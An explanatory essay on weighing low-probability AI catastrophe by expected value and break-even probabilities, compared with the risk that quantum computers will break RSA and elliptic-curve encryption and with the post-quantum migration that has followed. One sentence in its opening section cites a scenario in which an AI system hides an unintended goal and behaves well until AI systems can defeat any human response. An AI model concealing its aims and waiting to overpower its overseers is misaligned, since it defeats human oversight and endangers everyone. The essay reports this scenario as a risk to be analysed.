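# Expected-value reasoning about low-probability AI catastrophe, and the comparison with quantum computers breaking encryption

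## How multiplying probability by loss can justify action

One argument for taking precautions against artificial intelligence (AI) is that a catastrophe, even if improbable, would cause so great a loss that even a small reduction in its probability is worth large sacrifices. Greaves gives a general version of this argument in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*: the possible catastrophes from nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI are so large that any action that lowers their probability, even by a tiny amount, could plausibly have very high expected value.

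Governments and firms already act on an argument of the same form about quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets. Nobody has built such a machine, and perhaps nobody will, but work to replace that encryption has begun. The arguments about AI and quantum computers both multiply a probability by a loss, and most of the disagreement is about whether the estimates in both cases are good enough for that calculation.

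Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the loss it would cause requires first defining how large a loss counts as a catastrophe. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster from which humanity recovers, even after many thousands of years, is not existential, however many people it kills. An AI catastrophe is either kind of event, caused by AI systems. In one scenario that Shulman and Thornley sketch, developers train a system by rewarding good results, but the system acquires a different goal from the one they intended and behaves well until AI systems are collectively strong enough to defeat any human response.

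### What sort of probability goes into the product

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket that pays 100 dollars one time in ten, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 10 dollars, though no ticket pays 10. Expected utility is the same sum, except that it measures each outcome by how much it matters to the person who gets it, rather than in dollars. Someone who prefers a certain 50 dollars to a coin toss for 100 may therefore be consistent, because the second 50 dollars matters less to them than the first.

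Public bodies mostly use plain expected value. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) explains that a government can absorb a loss that would ruin an individual, so it can treat a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a billion dollars as a cost of ten million. This reasoning suits an airliner crash but works poorly for extinction, which would leave no institution to absorb the loss. For that reason, expected value probably understates the case for precaution against extinction. Other objections imply that it overstates the case, above all Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which expected value favors accepting a stranger's absurd promise because the promised payoff is so large.

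The probability in an expected-value calculation can be based on very different kinds of evidence. The chance of rolling a given number on a fair die is one in six, which can be checked by rolling the die a thousand times. Psychologists who study reasoning have often used similar tasks, such as drawing balls from urns or cards from a deck, because these tasks have right answers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) recounts critics' objection that uncertainty outside the laboratory often can't be treated so neatly.

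We can't repeat this century many times to count how often a catastrophe occurs, and Shulman and Thornley point out that no global catastrophe by their definition has ever happened. The probability we give to one is therefore a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical extrapolation, and trends in technology can all inform a credence. But two well-informed people can reach different credences from the same evidence without either making a mistake in arithmetic.

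Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They were thinking of problems such as climate change, but AI catastrophe seems to fit the definition in all three respects. People disagree about how an AI system would cause a catastrophe, how probable that is, and whether the loss includes generations who would never be born.

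Lempert and his co-authors accept that where the assumptions of expected value hold, weighting outcomes by their likelihood is the only logically consistent way to decide. They object to using it for the far future, where nobody knows the likelihood of the events that would matter most. Also, when the evidence permits a wide range of probabilities, each party will tend to choose the ones that support the policy it already wanted. One response is to use decision rules that need no single probability, but it helps to see first how far expected value can go.

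### The rule and the break-even probability

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe over some period if nobody takes the precaution, and L the loss if it happens. The precaution costs C and reduces the probability by a fraction r, where r = 1 means complete protection.

Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Taking the precaution costs C for certain and leaves a remaining expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. The precaution is worth taking if the second total is smaller than the first, and after subtraction that condition becomes:

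**p × r × L > C**

Stewart and Mueller apply this formula to airline security. They multiply the probability of a successful attack by the loss and by the reduction in risk, subtract the cost of the measure, and call the measure cost-effective if the result is positive.

The weak spot is p, the input people usually know least about. But the inequality can be turned round. Dividing both sides by r × L gives:

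**p > C / (r × L)**

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of catastrophe, above which a precaution is worth its cost. Calculating it does not require an estimate of p.

Suppose a city can build a flood barrier for 10 million dollars. A flood would do 5 billion dollars of damage, and the barrier would reduce the probability of that flood by 80 per cent. The break-even probability is 10 million divided by 4 billion (80 per cent of 5 billion), which is 0.25 per cent, or one in 400 over the life of the barrier. If the engineers think the probability of a flood without the barrier is around 1 per cent, the barrier saves an expected 40 million dollars and the city should build it. If they think it is 0.1 per cent, the expected saving is only 4 million dollars and the city should not build it. Whether the probability is 1 or 3 per cent makes no difference to the decision, because both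 are above the break-even point.

The method appeals to people who have to act on poor estimates, because they may only need to know that a risk exceeds some threshold. Shulman and Thornley rely on this when they write of catastrophe estimates that "It often suffices that the risks exceed some low value." The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a similar technique in regulation, in which an agency that cannot quantify a rule's benefits works out how large they would have to be to justify it.

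Stewart and Mueller's own results show how far apart the thresholds can lie for precautions against one and the same threat, a repeat of the attacks of 11 September 2001:

- Secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit while its door is open in flight, would cost about 13.5 million dollars a year across all US aircraft. They break even at an attack probability of 0.5 per cent a year, or one attack in 200 years.
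- A programme that arms pilots breaks even at 2 per cent a year.
- The air marshal service costs 1.2 billion dollars a year, and it would need more than two attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded.

An annual probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, so none can meet that last condition, and on these estimates the service cannot pay for itself. Marshals cost about ninety times as much as the barriers, but their threshold is more than 400 times as high. Since the loss is the same for both, the rest of the gap must come from r, which means that on these estimates the marshals remove less of the risk.

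The break-even method still requires judgement about whether p is above or below the break-even probability. It helps when informed estimates of p are all well above or all well below that threshold, but when they fall on both sides, the decision is as open as before.

### How low is a low probability?

People call very different probabilities "low". A sceptic might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion, while the philosopher Toby Ord, whose figure Shulman and Thornley use, puts existential risk from AI at one in ten over the next century. If a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion dollars and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, the precaution would be worth at most 10,000 dollars at one in a billion and a trillion dollars at one in ten. "Even if the probability is low, we should act" is therefore reasonable at one in ten, but at one in a billion it requires a far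 larger loss or a very cheap precaution.

The period a probability covers also matters. One chance in ten over a century is roughly one in a thousand per year, if the risk stays constant. Comparing the century figure for AI with Stewart and Mueller's yearly figure for hijackings therefore makes the ratio wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

There is a similar confusion about r, the fraction of the risk that a precaution removes. Writers on catastrophe often quote a precaution's benefit in percentage points, which is p × r. Removing a tenth of the risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points if the risk is 1 per cent, and by 1 percentage point if it is 10 per cent. So a claim that a programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points assumes that p is at least 0.1 per cent, which is far higher than one in a million.

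### False alarms and missed alarms

Weather forecasters have used a simpler form of this rule for about a century. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. This form assumes that protection works completely, so r is 1 and the break-even probability is C divided by L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example that if protection costs a tenth of the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1.

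Preparing for a harm that never comes (a false alarm) costs C, and failing to prepare for one that does come (a missed alarm) costs L. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through an example with frost. Freezes occur one day in thirty, an unprotected freeze costs 1 unit, and protection costs 0.1 units a day. Over thirty days, never protecting costs 1 unit on average and always protecting costs 3. With a perfect forecast, the cost would be only 0.1. The break-even probability of one in ten is higher than the actual frequency of one in thirty, so without a useful forecast the user does better to take the occasional loss.

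When the possible loss is much larger, action is justified at a lower probability, so most correct decisions to act will turn out to be false alarms. If the city builds its flood barrier at exactly the break-even probability of one in 400, the flood will never come in 399 cases out of 400. The absence of a flood doesn't show that the city was wrong to build, just as a house that never burns down doesn't show that its owner was wrong to insure it. But it is also little evidence that the risk estimate was accurate, because there would most probably be no flood even if an adviser had exaggerated the risk tenfold. A weather service can find out which advisers exaggerate because it has thousands of forecasts to check. No such record exists for existential catastrophes, and a single failure to warn of one would leave nobody able to start a record.

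Stephenson also found that the best rate of false alarms depends on what the user is trying to avoid. In his simulation, the user with the lowest average loss accepted false alarms on 8 per cent of the days without frost, while the user who wanted to limit the worst total losses accepted them on 23 per cent. For rare disasters, this means that a decision-maker who cares most about avoiding ruin has reason to accept more wasted preparation than would minimize expected loss.

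The other result is less favourable to the argument for precaution. As an event becomes rarer, never protecting eventually beats always protecting. Stephenson argues that this happens because the loss has an upper limit, so the ratio of cost to loss cannot shrink towards zero along with the probability. The simplest form of the AI argument avoids this result only by making the loss, L, enormous, so it depends heavily on how large L is and who decides that.

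### Four inputs to dispute

Any of the four inputs can be wrong while the other three are right. In the flood barrier example, a different estimate of p could change whether the city is above or below the threshold of 0.25 per cent, but it would not change the threshold itself. For AI, p is hard to estimate because the people who publish forecasts of extinction have no past cases to calibrate against.

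If the flood would do ten times the damage, the threshold falls to 0.025 per cent. What counts as damage is often a choice. In an earlier study of buildings, bridges and aircraft, Stewart (2010) found that counting indirect losses, such as interrupted business, made protection against terrorism cost-effective even where the probability of attack was not high. The same choice arises for AI on a larger scale, because L depends on whether it covers only people alive now or also everyone who might have lived later. Estimates of the value of reducing AI risk show the effect of this choice directly. Pascal's mugging and the extreme tail of climate forecasts show what happens when L has no upper limit. The threshold falls towards zero, and almost any p is enough to justify action.

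If the barrier instead removes only 8 per cent of the risk, the threshold rises tenfold, to 2.5 per cent. The share of risk removed, r, gets less attention than p and may be harder to defend, because the severity of an outcome does not make a particular remedy effective. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the measures they list against nuclear war, a danger that people have studied for decades. A precaution could even increase the risk, in which case r is negative and no probability justifies it. The comparison between AI and encryption mainly concerns r. Cryptographers have replacement methods that they believe will resist a quantum computer and that an organisation can install, whereas AI safety has research programmes but no finished equivalent.

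The remaining input is C, the cost of protection. If the barrier actually costs 30 million dollars, the threshold triples to 0.75 per cent. The purchase price is seldom the whole cost. Stewart also found that opportunity costs, the value of whatever else the money and effort could have done, can be considerable and make protection less cost-effective. For AI, these would include the benefits people forgo if caution slows development, such as the cures for diseases that Shulman and Thornley mention. The role of cost is clearest in the replacement of today's encryption, because organisations have to pay for it whether or not anyone ever builds a quantum computer that can break it.

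## How quantum computers threaten today's encryption, and the move to replace it

Organisations mainly have to replace public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret while others listen in. Older methods depend on a shared key, a secret number used to scramble and unscramble messages, which the two sides must first find a safe way to exchange. Public-key encryption instead uses a pair of keys. The owner publishes one, which anybody can use to scramble a message, and keeps the other private to unscramble it. Digital signatures use the pair in reverse, so the owner signs with the private key and anybody can check the signature with the public one.

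A web browser uses both public-key and shared-key encryption. According to APNIC's *Don't throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), public-key methods are too slow to encrypt every packet of data. The browser therefore uses a public-key method only to agree on a shared key at the start of a connection, then switches to a shared-key method such as AES. An eavesdropper who breaks the opening exchange gets the shared key and can decrypt the rest of the connection.

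RSA, one of the two main public-key methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The key's owner picks two large prime numbers and multiplies them to get a number N. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from N. In RSA-2048, a common version, N is 2,048 binary digits long, or about 617 decimal digits.

A toy version with the primes 3 and 11 shows how the keys work. The public key is N = 33 and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner recovers the message with a private exponent, 7, because 31⁷ divided by 33 leaves the remainder 4. To find the 7, the owner used the primes to compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then looked for a number that, multiplied by the public exponent 3, gives one more than a multiple of 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can find the private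 exponent the same way.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His algorithm doesn't search for the factors directly. It finds how often a certain sequence repeats, and the factors follow from that with a little arithmetic. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which sets out the algorithm in a form that a computer can check, uses the name "order finding" for this step. For N = 33 the steps are:

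1. Pick a number smaller than 33 that shares no factor with it, such as 5.
2. Divide 5, 5², 5³ and so on by 33 and note the remainders. They run 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, and then start again at 5. The sequence repeats every ten steps, so its period is 10.
3. Since 5¹⁰ leaves the remainder 1, 5¹⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 33. It also equals (5⁵ − 1) × (5⁵ + 1).
4. 5⁵ leaves the remainder 23, so the two brackets leave 22 and 24. Neither is a multiple of 33, so each must contain one of its factors. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 33 is 11, and that of 24 and 33 is 3.

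Some starting numbers fail. With 4 the period is 5, which is odd, so step 3 doesn't work. With 2 the period is again 10, but one of the brackets is a multiple of 33 and the other shares no factor with 33. The remedy is to try another number, and on average this doesn't take many attempts.

An ordinary computer can do steps 1, 3 and 4 quickly, even for a 2,048-bit number. Step 2 would take it too long, because the period can be nearly as large as N, so Shor's algorithm uses a quantum computer for that step.

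A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Eleven qubits can be in a superposition of all the whole numbers from 0 to 2,047. The machine treats these numbers as exponents and computes the remainders for all of them in a single pass. But a measurement returns only one result, picked at random, so the pass is useless on its own.

Suppose the machine measures the remainder and gets 26. The superposition then contains only the exponents that give 26, which are 3, 13, 23 and so on, spaced ten apart. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform makes most possible readings cancel out, leaving the likely ones close to multiples of 2,048 ÷ 10, or 204.8. If the machine reads 614, an ordinary computer works out that 614 ÷ 2,048 is very close to 3/10, and the denominator, 10, is the period. A reading of 410 would suggest 1/5 and so a period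 of 5. The computer would check that period and find it wrong, and the quantum machine would have to run again.

Experiments can still factor only numbers of around 35, according to APNIC. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) explains that breaking RSA-2048 would take billions of operations without an error, while a machine that cannot correct its errors can perform thousands.

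### Elliptic curves and shared keys

The other main public-key method uses elliptic curves. Its private key is a number k, and its public key is the point Q you get by adding a fixed starting point P to itself k times, under a special rule for adding points on a curve. Recovering k from P and Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Shor's algorithm solves it too, because the problem also has a repeating pattern. For whole numbers a and b, the sum aP + bQ stays the same when a goes up by k and b goes down by one, so finding the pattern reveals k.

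Elliptic-curve cryptography is harder than RSA for ordinary computers to break, so it can use shorter keys. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, equate a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with a 3,072-bit RSA key. Shorter keys are a weakness against a quantum computer, because the computing resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mostly on key length. For this reason the computer scientist Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, expects elliptic curves to be broken somewhat before RSA. Elliptic curves are best known for their use in cryptocurrencies, but they also protect web connections, messaging, electronic passports and software updates.

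Shared-key methods mostly survive because they have no period for Shor's algorithm to find. The best general attack on them is another quantum method, Grover's algorithm, which searches 2¹²⁸ possible keys in about 2⁶⁴ steps. Mothukuri and Parizi therefore put the strength of AES with a 128-bit key (AES-128) at 64 bits, but APNIC quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda as saying that AES-128 is safe and that no key sizes have to change.

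The two statements are compatible because Grover's steps have to run one after another, and splitting the search among many machines helps less than one might expect. At an illustrative speed of one step per microsecond, 2⁶⁴ steps would take more than 580,000 years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts shared-key methods of 128 bits or more for the post-quantum era, so organisations have to change how they agree on keys and sign documents, but they can keep most of their encryption.

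### Physical and logical qubits

A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom, and it is prone to errors. Designers commonly assume one error in every thousand operations, which would ruin Shor's algorithm almost immediately. They therefore encode each reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, in many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures whether groups of neighbouring qubits are consistent with each other. This shows where an error has occurred without reading the data itself, since reading it would destroy the superposition.

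Adding qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable only if the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, the extra qubits introduce more errors than they help to correct. Google's 105-qubit Willow chip got below this threshold in 2024, which Mothukuri and Parizi count as a milestone. The result settled an old doubt about whether error correction could work on such hardware, although the chip has thousands of times too few qubits to attack RSA.

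Published estimates of how many qubits are needed to break encryption can look contradictory because some count logical qubits and others count physical ones. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), breaking RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography takes one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, but hundreds of thousands to millions of physical ones.

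*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) calculates how many physical qubits an attack would need. The algorithm keeps 1,280 logical qubits in dense storage at 430 physical qubits each, or about 550,000. Another 131 logical qubits must be ready for use and need 1,352 physical qubits each, or about 177,000. The computing area takes 170,000 more. The total is just under 900,000, which Gidney rounds up to a million for safety. One run takes about 12 hours, and an attacker should expect to need about nine runs, so Gidney estimates that the whole job would take less than a week.

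### How the estimates fell

Six years earlier, the standard estimate was 20 million physical qubits, about twenty times as many, from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019). Both estimates assume a flat grid of qubits, each connected only to its nearest neighbours, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, an error-correction cycle of one microsecond and a control system that reacts within ten microseconds. With the hardware assumptions unchanged, the reduction came from better arithmetic, denser storage and a more efficient way to prepare the special quantum states that the computation uses. Gidney also accepted a longer running time.

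He wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the machine. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) changed those assumptions and presented a design that would break RSA-2048 in about a month with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, at the same error rate and cycle time. The design uses error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. These codes need connections between qubits that are not neighbours.

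Aaronson found the claim plausible, though he had not checked the details. His main worry was that such codes are harder to build. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, are more critical. They point out that each qubit would need ten connections, that nobody has simulated the codes extensively, and that there are no efficient methods for decoding the errors. They think a larger machine with simpler wiring is probably easier to build.

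In March 2026, Babbush and his co-authors, most of them at Google, estimated that breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and 18 to 23 minutes, on the same kind of flat grid that Gidney assumed. An attacker could do half of the computation before knowing which key to attack, leaving 9 to 12 minutes of work once the key appears. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to forge a competing payment in time.

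The Google team withheld the circuits behind this estimate to avoid helping attackers. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the underlying details. The proof supports the claimed size of the central circuit, which the team tested on 9,000 random inputs. The estimates of physical qubits and running time still depend on hardware that nobody has built at that scale.

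The lowest of the March figures came from Oratomic, a company in Pasadena whose machines would use single atoms held and moved by laser light. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) study designs with 10,000 to 26,000 qubits for the same elliptic-curve problem. Because the atoms can move, distant qubits are easier to connect. But the machine would be slow. The team assumes an error-correction cycle of one millisecond, a thousand times longer than Google's, and a recent experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds.

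The fastest of these designs takes about ten days according to the main text, although the abstract gives "a few days". The slowest would take roughly a hundred times as long, or about three years for a single key, which is fast enough to read an old state secret but too slow to intercept a payment.

In October 2026, Pappalardo and colleagues, most of them at the French company Alice & Bob, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 physical qubits. Their design uses "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that naturally suppress one of the two main types of error. The estimate assumes that the suppressed type occurs only about once in 100 years per qubit, which they acknowledge is far beyond anything measured so far. If it occurred about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

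| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Main hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors, 1 microsecond cycle |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% errors, 1 microsecond cycle, connections beyond neighbours |
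| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Same as 2019 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 10,000 to 26,000 | 10 days at best | Movable atoms, 1 millisecond cycle |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 1 millisecond cycle |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, one type of error almost absent |

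Extrapolating the fall in estimates from 20 million qubits to 23,000 would be a mistake. Only Gidney's two estimates and Google's share the same hardware assumptions, and Google's is for a different target. The lower estimates are for machines that are smaller but harder to build. On slow hardware with a 0.1 per cent error rate, for example, Webster and colleagues' own design would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. The lowest estimates also come from companies that are developing those designs.

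Still, the estimate fell from 20 million qubits to under one million without easier assumptions, so the hardware has less far to go. Cain and colleagues report that experimenters have run error-corrected computations on up to 500 atoms, and have trapped 6,100 but not yet computed with them. Getting from there to 10,000 working qubits would be difficult, but that target is much closer than 20 million.

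### Harvest now, decrypt later

Anyone who can tap a line can record encrypted traffic now and keep it until there is a CRQC, a quantum computer able to break today's public-key encryption. This practice, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", is one of the reasons for *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June 2026.

Little is publicly known about how much recording goes on. Mothukuri and Parizi describe two incidents in which internet traffic took a suspicious route. In June 2019, traffic for several European mobile networks passed through China Telecom for more than two hours, and in April 2020, traffic for Google, Amazon and other companies passed through the Russian operator Rostelecom for about an hour. They concede that configuration errors can cause such detours. The incidents show that large-scale interception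 is possible, but not that anyone kept the data. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a briefing for government contractors, treats the collection as an established fact, whereas three US security agencies have warned only that it may be happening.

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting time pressure as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the number of years an organisation needs to migrate to new encryption, and z the number of years until a CRQC exists. The organisation is in trouble if

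**x + y > z**

A hypothetical hospital needs to keep each message secret for 10 years (x = 10) and will take 5 years to replace its encryption (y = 5), but an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in 3 years (z = 3). The last message sent under the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15. From year 3 to year 15, the attacker can therefore read at least some messages that should still be secret. This exposure lasts x + y − z = 12 years.

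The hospital couldn't avoid all exposure by migrating faster. Even if it finished tonight, making y equal to 0, 10 would still be greater than 3, and a message recorded today would become readable seven years too early. Messages sent in the past seven years are also exposed if somebody recorded them, because they will still be sensitive when the machine arrives. Migration can protect only the messages the hospital has yet to send, and each year cut from the migration shortens the exposure by one year.

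Signatures are different because nobody can forge one until the machine exists. For them, x mostly does not matter, and the risk arises if y is greater than z. In the hospital example, an attacker could sign documents or software updates in the hospital's name for two years, from year 3 to year 5.

Five years is also an optimistic value for y. According to NIST, as reported in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, earlier cryptographic migrations took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use. If an organisation starts in 2026 and takes ten years, a CRQC built before 2036 would leave it exposed, even if none of its data had to stay secret for more than a day.

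### The replacement and its deadlines

NIST opened an international competition for replacements in 2016. Cryptographers submitted dozens of candidates and spent several years attacking each other's designs. In August 2024, NIST published the first three standards. One, ML-KEM, lets two parties agree on a shared key. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for digital signatures.

All three run on ordinary computers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is hard to find the point nearest to a given position. SLH-DSA depends on hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. Its security assumption is more conservative, but its signatures are 17 to 50 kilobytes, according to Mothukuri and Parizi, compared with 64 bytes for a typical elliptic-curve signature.

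Nobody has proved that a quantum computer can't solve the lattice problems. In a reply to a reader under his blog post *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, Aaronson notes that mathematicians have tried for 30 years to extend Shor's algorithm to a closely related problem without success. He takes this as some evidence that the problem is hard, but calls every assumption of this kind "ultimately a leap of faith".

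Governments have nonetheless set dates. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most sensitive systems agree on encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures. Two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Keys come first because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer is available, while forging a signature requires a quantum computer at the time of the forgery, according to *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline*, a comparison of official timetables by Live Trading News. The British and European dates in the table come from the same comparison.

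| | Preparation | Most sensitive systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Agency plans by October 2026 | Keys by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Goals and inventory by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | National strategies by end of 2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 for medium-risk uses |

Under its own roadmap, finalised on 27 October 2026, NIST will deprecate the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that the data's owner may keep using a deprecated method after weighing the risk, but may no longer use a disallowed one for the specified purpose. These rules bind federal agencies, and most private firms will encounter them through their suppliers and contracts. The executive order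 asks for a proposed rule by December 2026 that would require many federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

Some companies plan to be faster. Google policy analyst Eugenia Lostri told congressional staff at a November 2026 briefing that her company had set a target of 2029, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, is aiming for the same year.

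In a July 2024 report to Congress, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director estimated that federal agencies would spend about 7.1 billion dollars between 2025 and 2035 on replacing their encryption, excluding national security systems. The estimate is rough and predates the deadlines of 2030 and 2031. Much of the expense comes from old equipment that can't run the new methods. At the November briefing, Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at the law firm Venable, said that agencies with older hardware could face high costs and that some might have to move to cloud services.

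The easiest part of the migration has gone quickly. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that most of the human web traffic it handled already used post-quantum key agreement. A few browser makers and network companies could make this change through software updates that most users didn't notice. Post-quantum key agreement protects those connections against "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, but it doesn't replace the signatures that prove a website's identity. It also doesn't protect bank terminals, industrial equipment or internal networks that nobody has updated.

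### When a CRQC might arrive

Mosca's inequality treats z as a known number, but as of November 2026 no CRQC was known to exist, and estimates of its arrival differ widely. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, regularly surveys quantum computing experts. According to Mothukuri and Parizi, the estimated probability of a CRQC by 2034 rose from 17 per cent in its 2022 survey to 34 per cent in its 2024 survey.

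The increase is informative, but experts in this field have been too optimistic before, and Mothukuri and Parizi themselves point to repeated delays over the past two decades. On the other hand, the 2024 survey predates Gidney's estimate of under a million qubits and all the 2026 estimates, so its respondents may have thought the machine had to be far larger than now appears necessary.

More recent statements point to earlier dates, though they are less systematic. Lostri said in November 2026 that Google thinks the time left is shrinking, and attributed this to theoretical advances in algorithms and error correction. The Mondaq briefing still describes a range of 5 to 20 years as mainstream.

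Aaronson issued his warning about a month after the March papers. People whose judgement on quantum hardware and error correction he trusts more than his own were telling him that a machine able to break deployed encryption "ought to be possible by around 2029". He does not name them, and he adds that they may be too optimistic and that he is not an expert on timing. The estimate still carries some weight because Aaronson has written about quantum computing for two decades and was willing to urge his readers to switch encryption on the basis of it.

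Some people expect no such machine at all. Aaronson reports that the computer scientist Leonid Levin regards quantum computing as a hoax and that the experiments of the past 25 years have not changed his mind. Gidney, whose work has helped lower the estimates, wrote in 2025 that he did not expect a sufficiently large machine by 2030, but he still supported the 2030 and 2035 deadlines.

A survey probability can replace the single number z. Suppose, for illustration, that 34 per cent over ten years reflects the same chance every year. That chance is about 4 per cent, which compounds to about 46 per cent over fifteen years, so an organisation with x = 10 and y = 5 would have nearly an even chance of failing Mosca's test. With the older figure of 17 per cent, the chance of failing would be about 24 per cent.

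## Why cryptographers act on a threat that may never come

Near-even odds of failing Mosca's test would persuade most organisations to replace their encryption, but those odds came from a survey, and anyone who distrusts it can put the probability much lower. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, argues that engineers should hurry even if the probability is low. Valsorda, who works on the cryptography code in the Go programming language's standard library, wrote the post about a week after the March estimates appeared. He had been drafting a calmer article, which recommended switching key agreement at once but taking time to adapt protocols to the larger post-quantum signatures. He abandoned it because he now wants the whole migration finished by 2029 rather than 2035.

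Valsorda asks whether anyone can be sure that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) will *not* exist in 2030. He does not see how a non-expert could look at what the experts say and conclude that the chance is below 1 per cent. A decision-maker who asks only whether a CRQC will exist in 2030 is likely to answer "probably not" and do nothing.

These are two different tests. Nobody can be sure of anything about 2030, so requiring certainty that a threat won't arrive would justify preparing for every conceivable one. The 1 per cent test is more useful because many threats fail it. Whether the quantum threat passes, and whether that is enough to justify the cost of preparing, depends on how far to trust the experts, how large the loss would be, and how much security users are owed.

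### Experts, losses and standards

Valsorda admits that he doesn't understand all the physics in the March papers. He relies on people who do, or who are closer to it, such as Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg of Google, whose deadline is 2029. He also cites Aaronson, who compared the present with 1939 and 1940, when research on nuclear fission disappeared from public view.

Deferring to experts in this way can't produce an exact probability, but it makes a very low one hard to defend. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the experts are right about a cryptographically relevant quantum computer being possible by 2029, and a one-in-three chance that, if they are right, somebody builds it in time. The combined probability is about 1.7 per cent. To get below 1 per cent without changing the second estimate, the manager would have to give the experts less than a 3 per cent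 chance of being right, which is a strong opinion for somebody outside the field.

Valsorda quotes the experts who are worried, so his selection could be challenged. But even Gidney, who is less worried about 2030, supported the official deadlines.

Valsorda tells his colleagues that they are betting with their users' lives, but he doesn't estimate the loss. Whether a 1 per cent chance justifies acting depends on how large that loss would be. At 1 per cent, the 7.1-billion-dollar federal migration in the United States would have to prevent at least 710 billion dollars of damage if an attack came in order to break even. Damage on that scale is conceivable if an attacker could read a government's messages and forge its signatures, but somebody still has to make the case. A furniture shop whose only secrets are its orders would find its own migration harder to justify.

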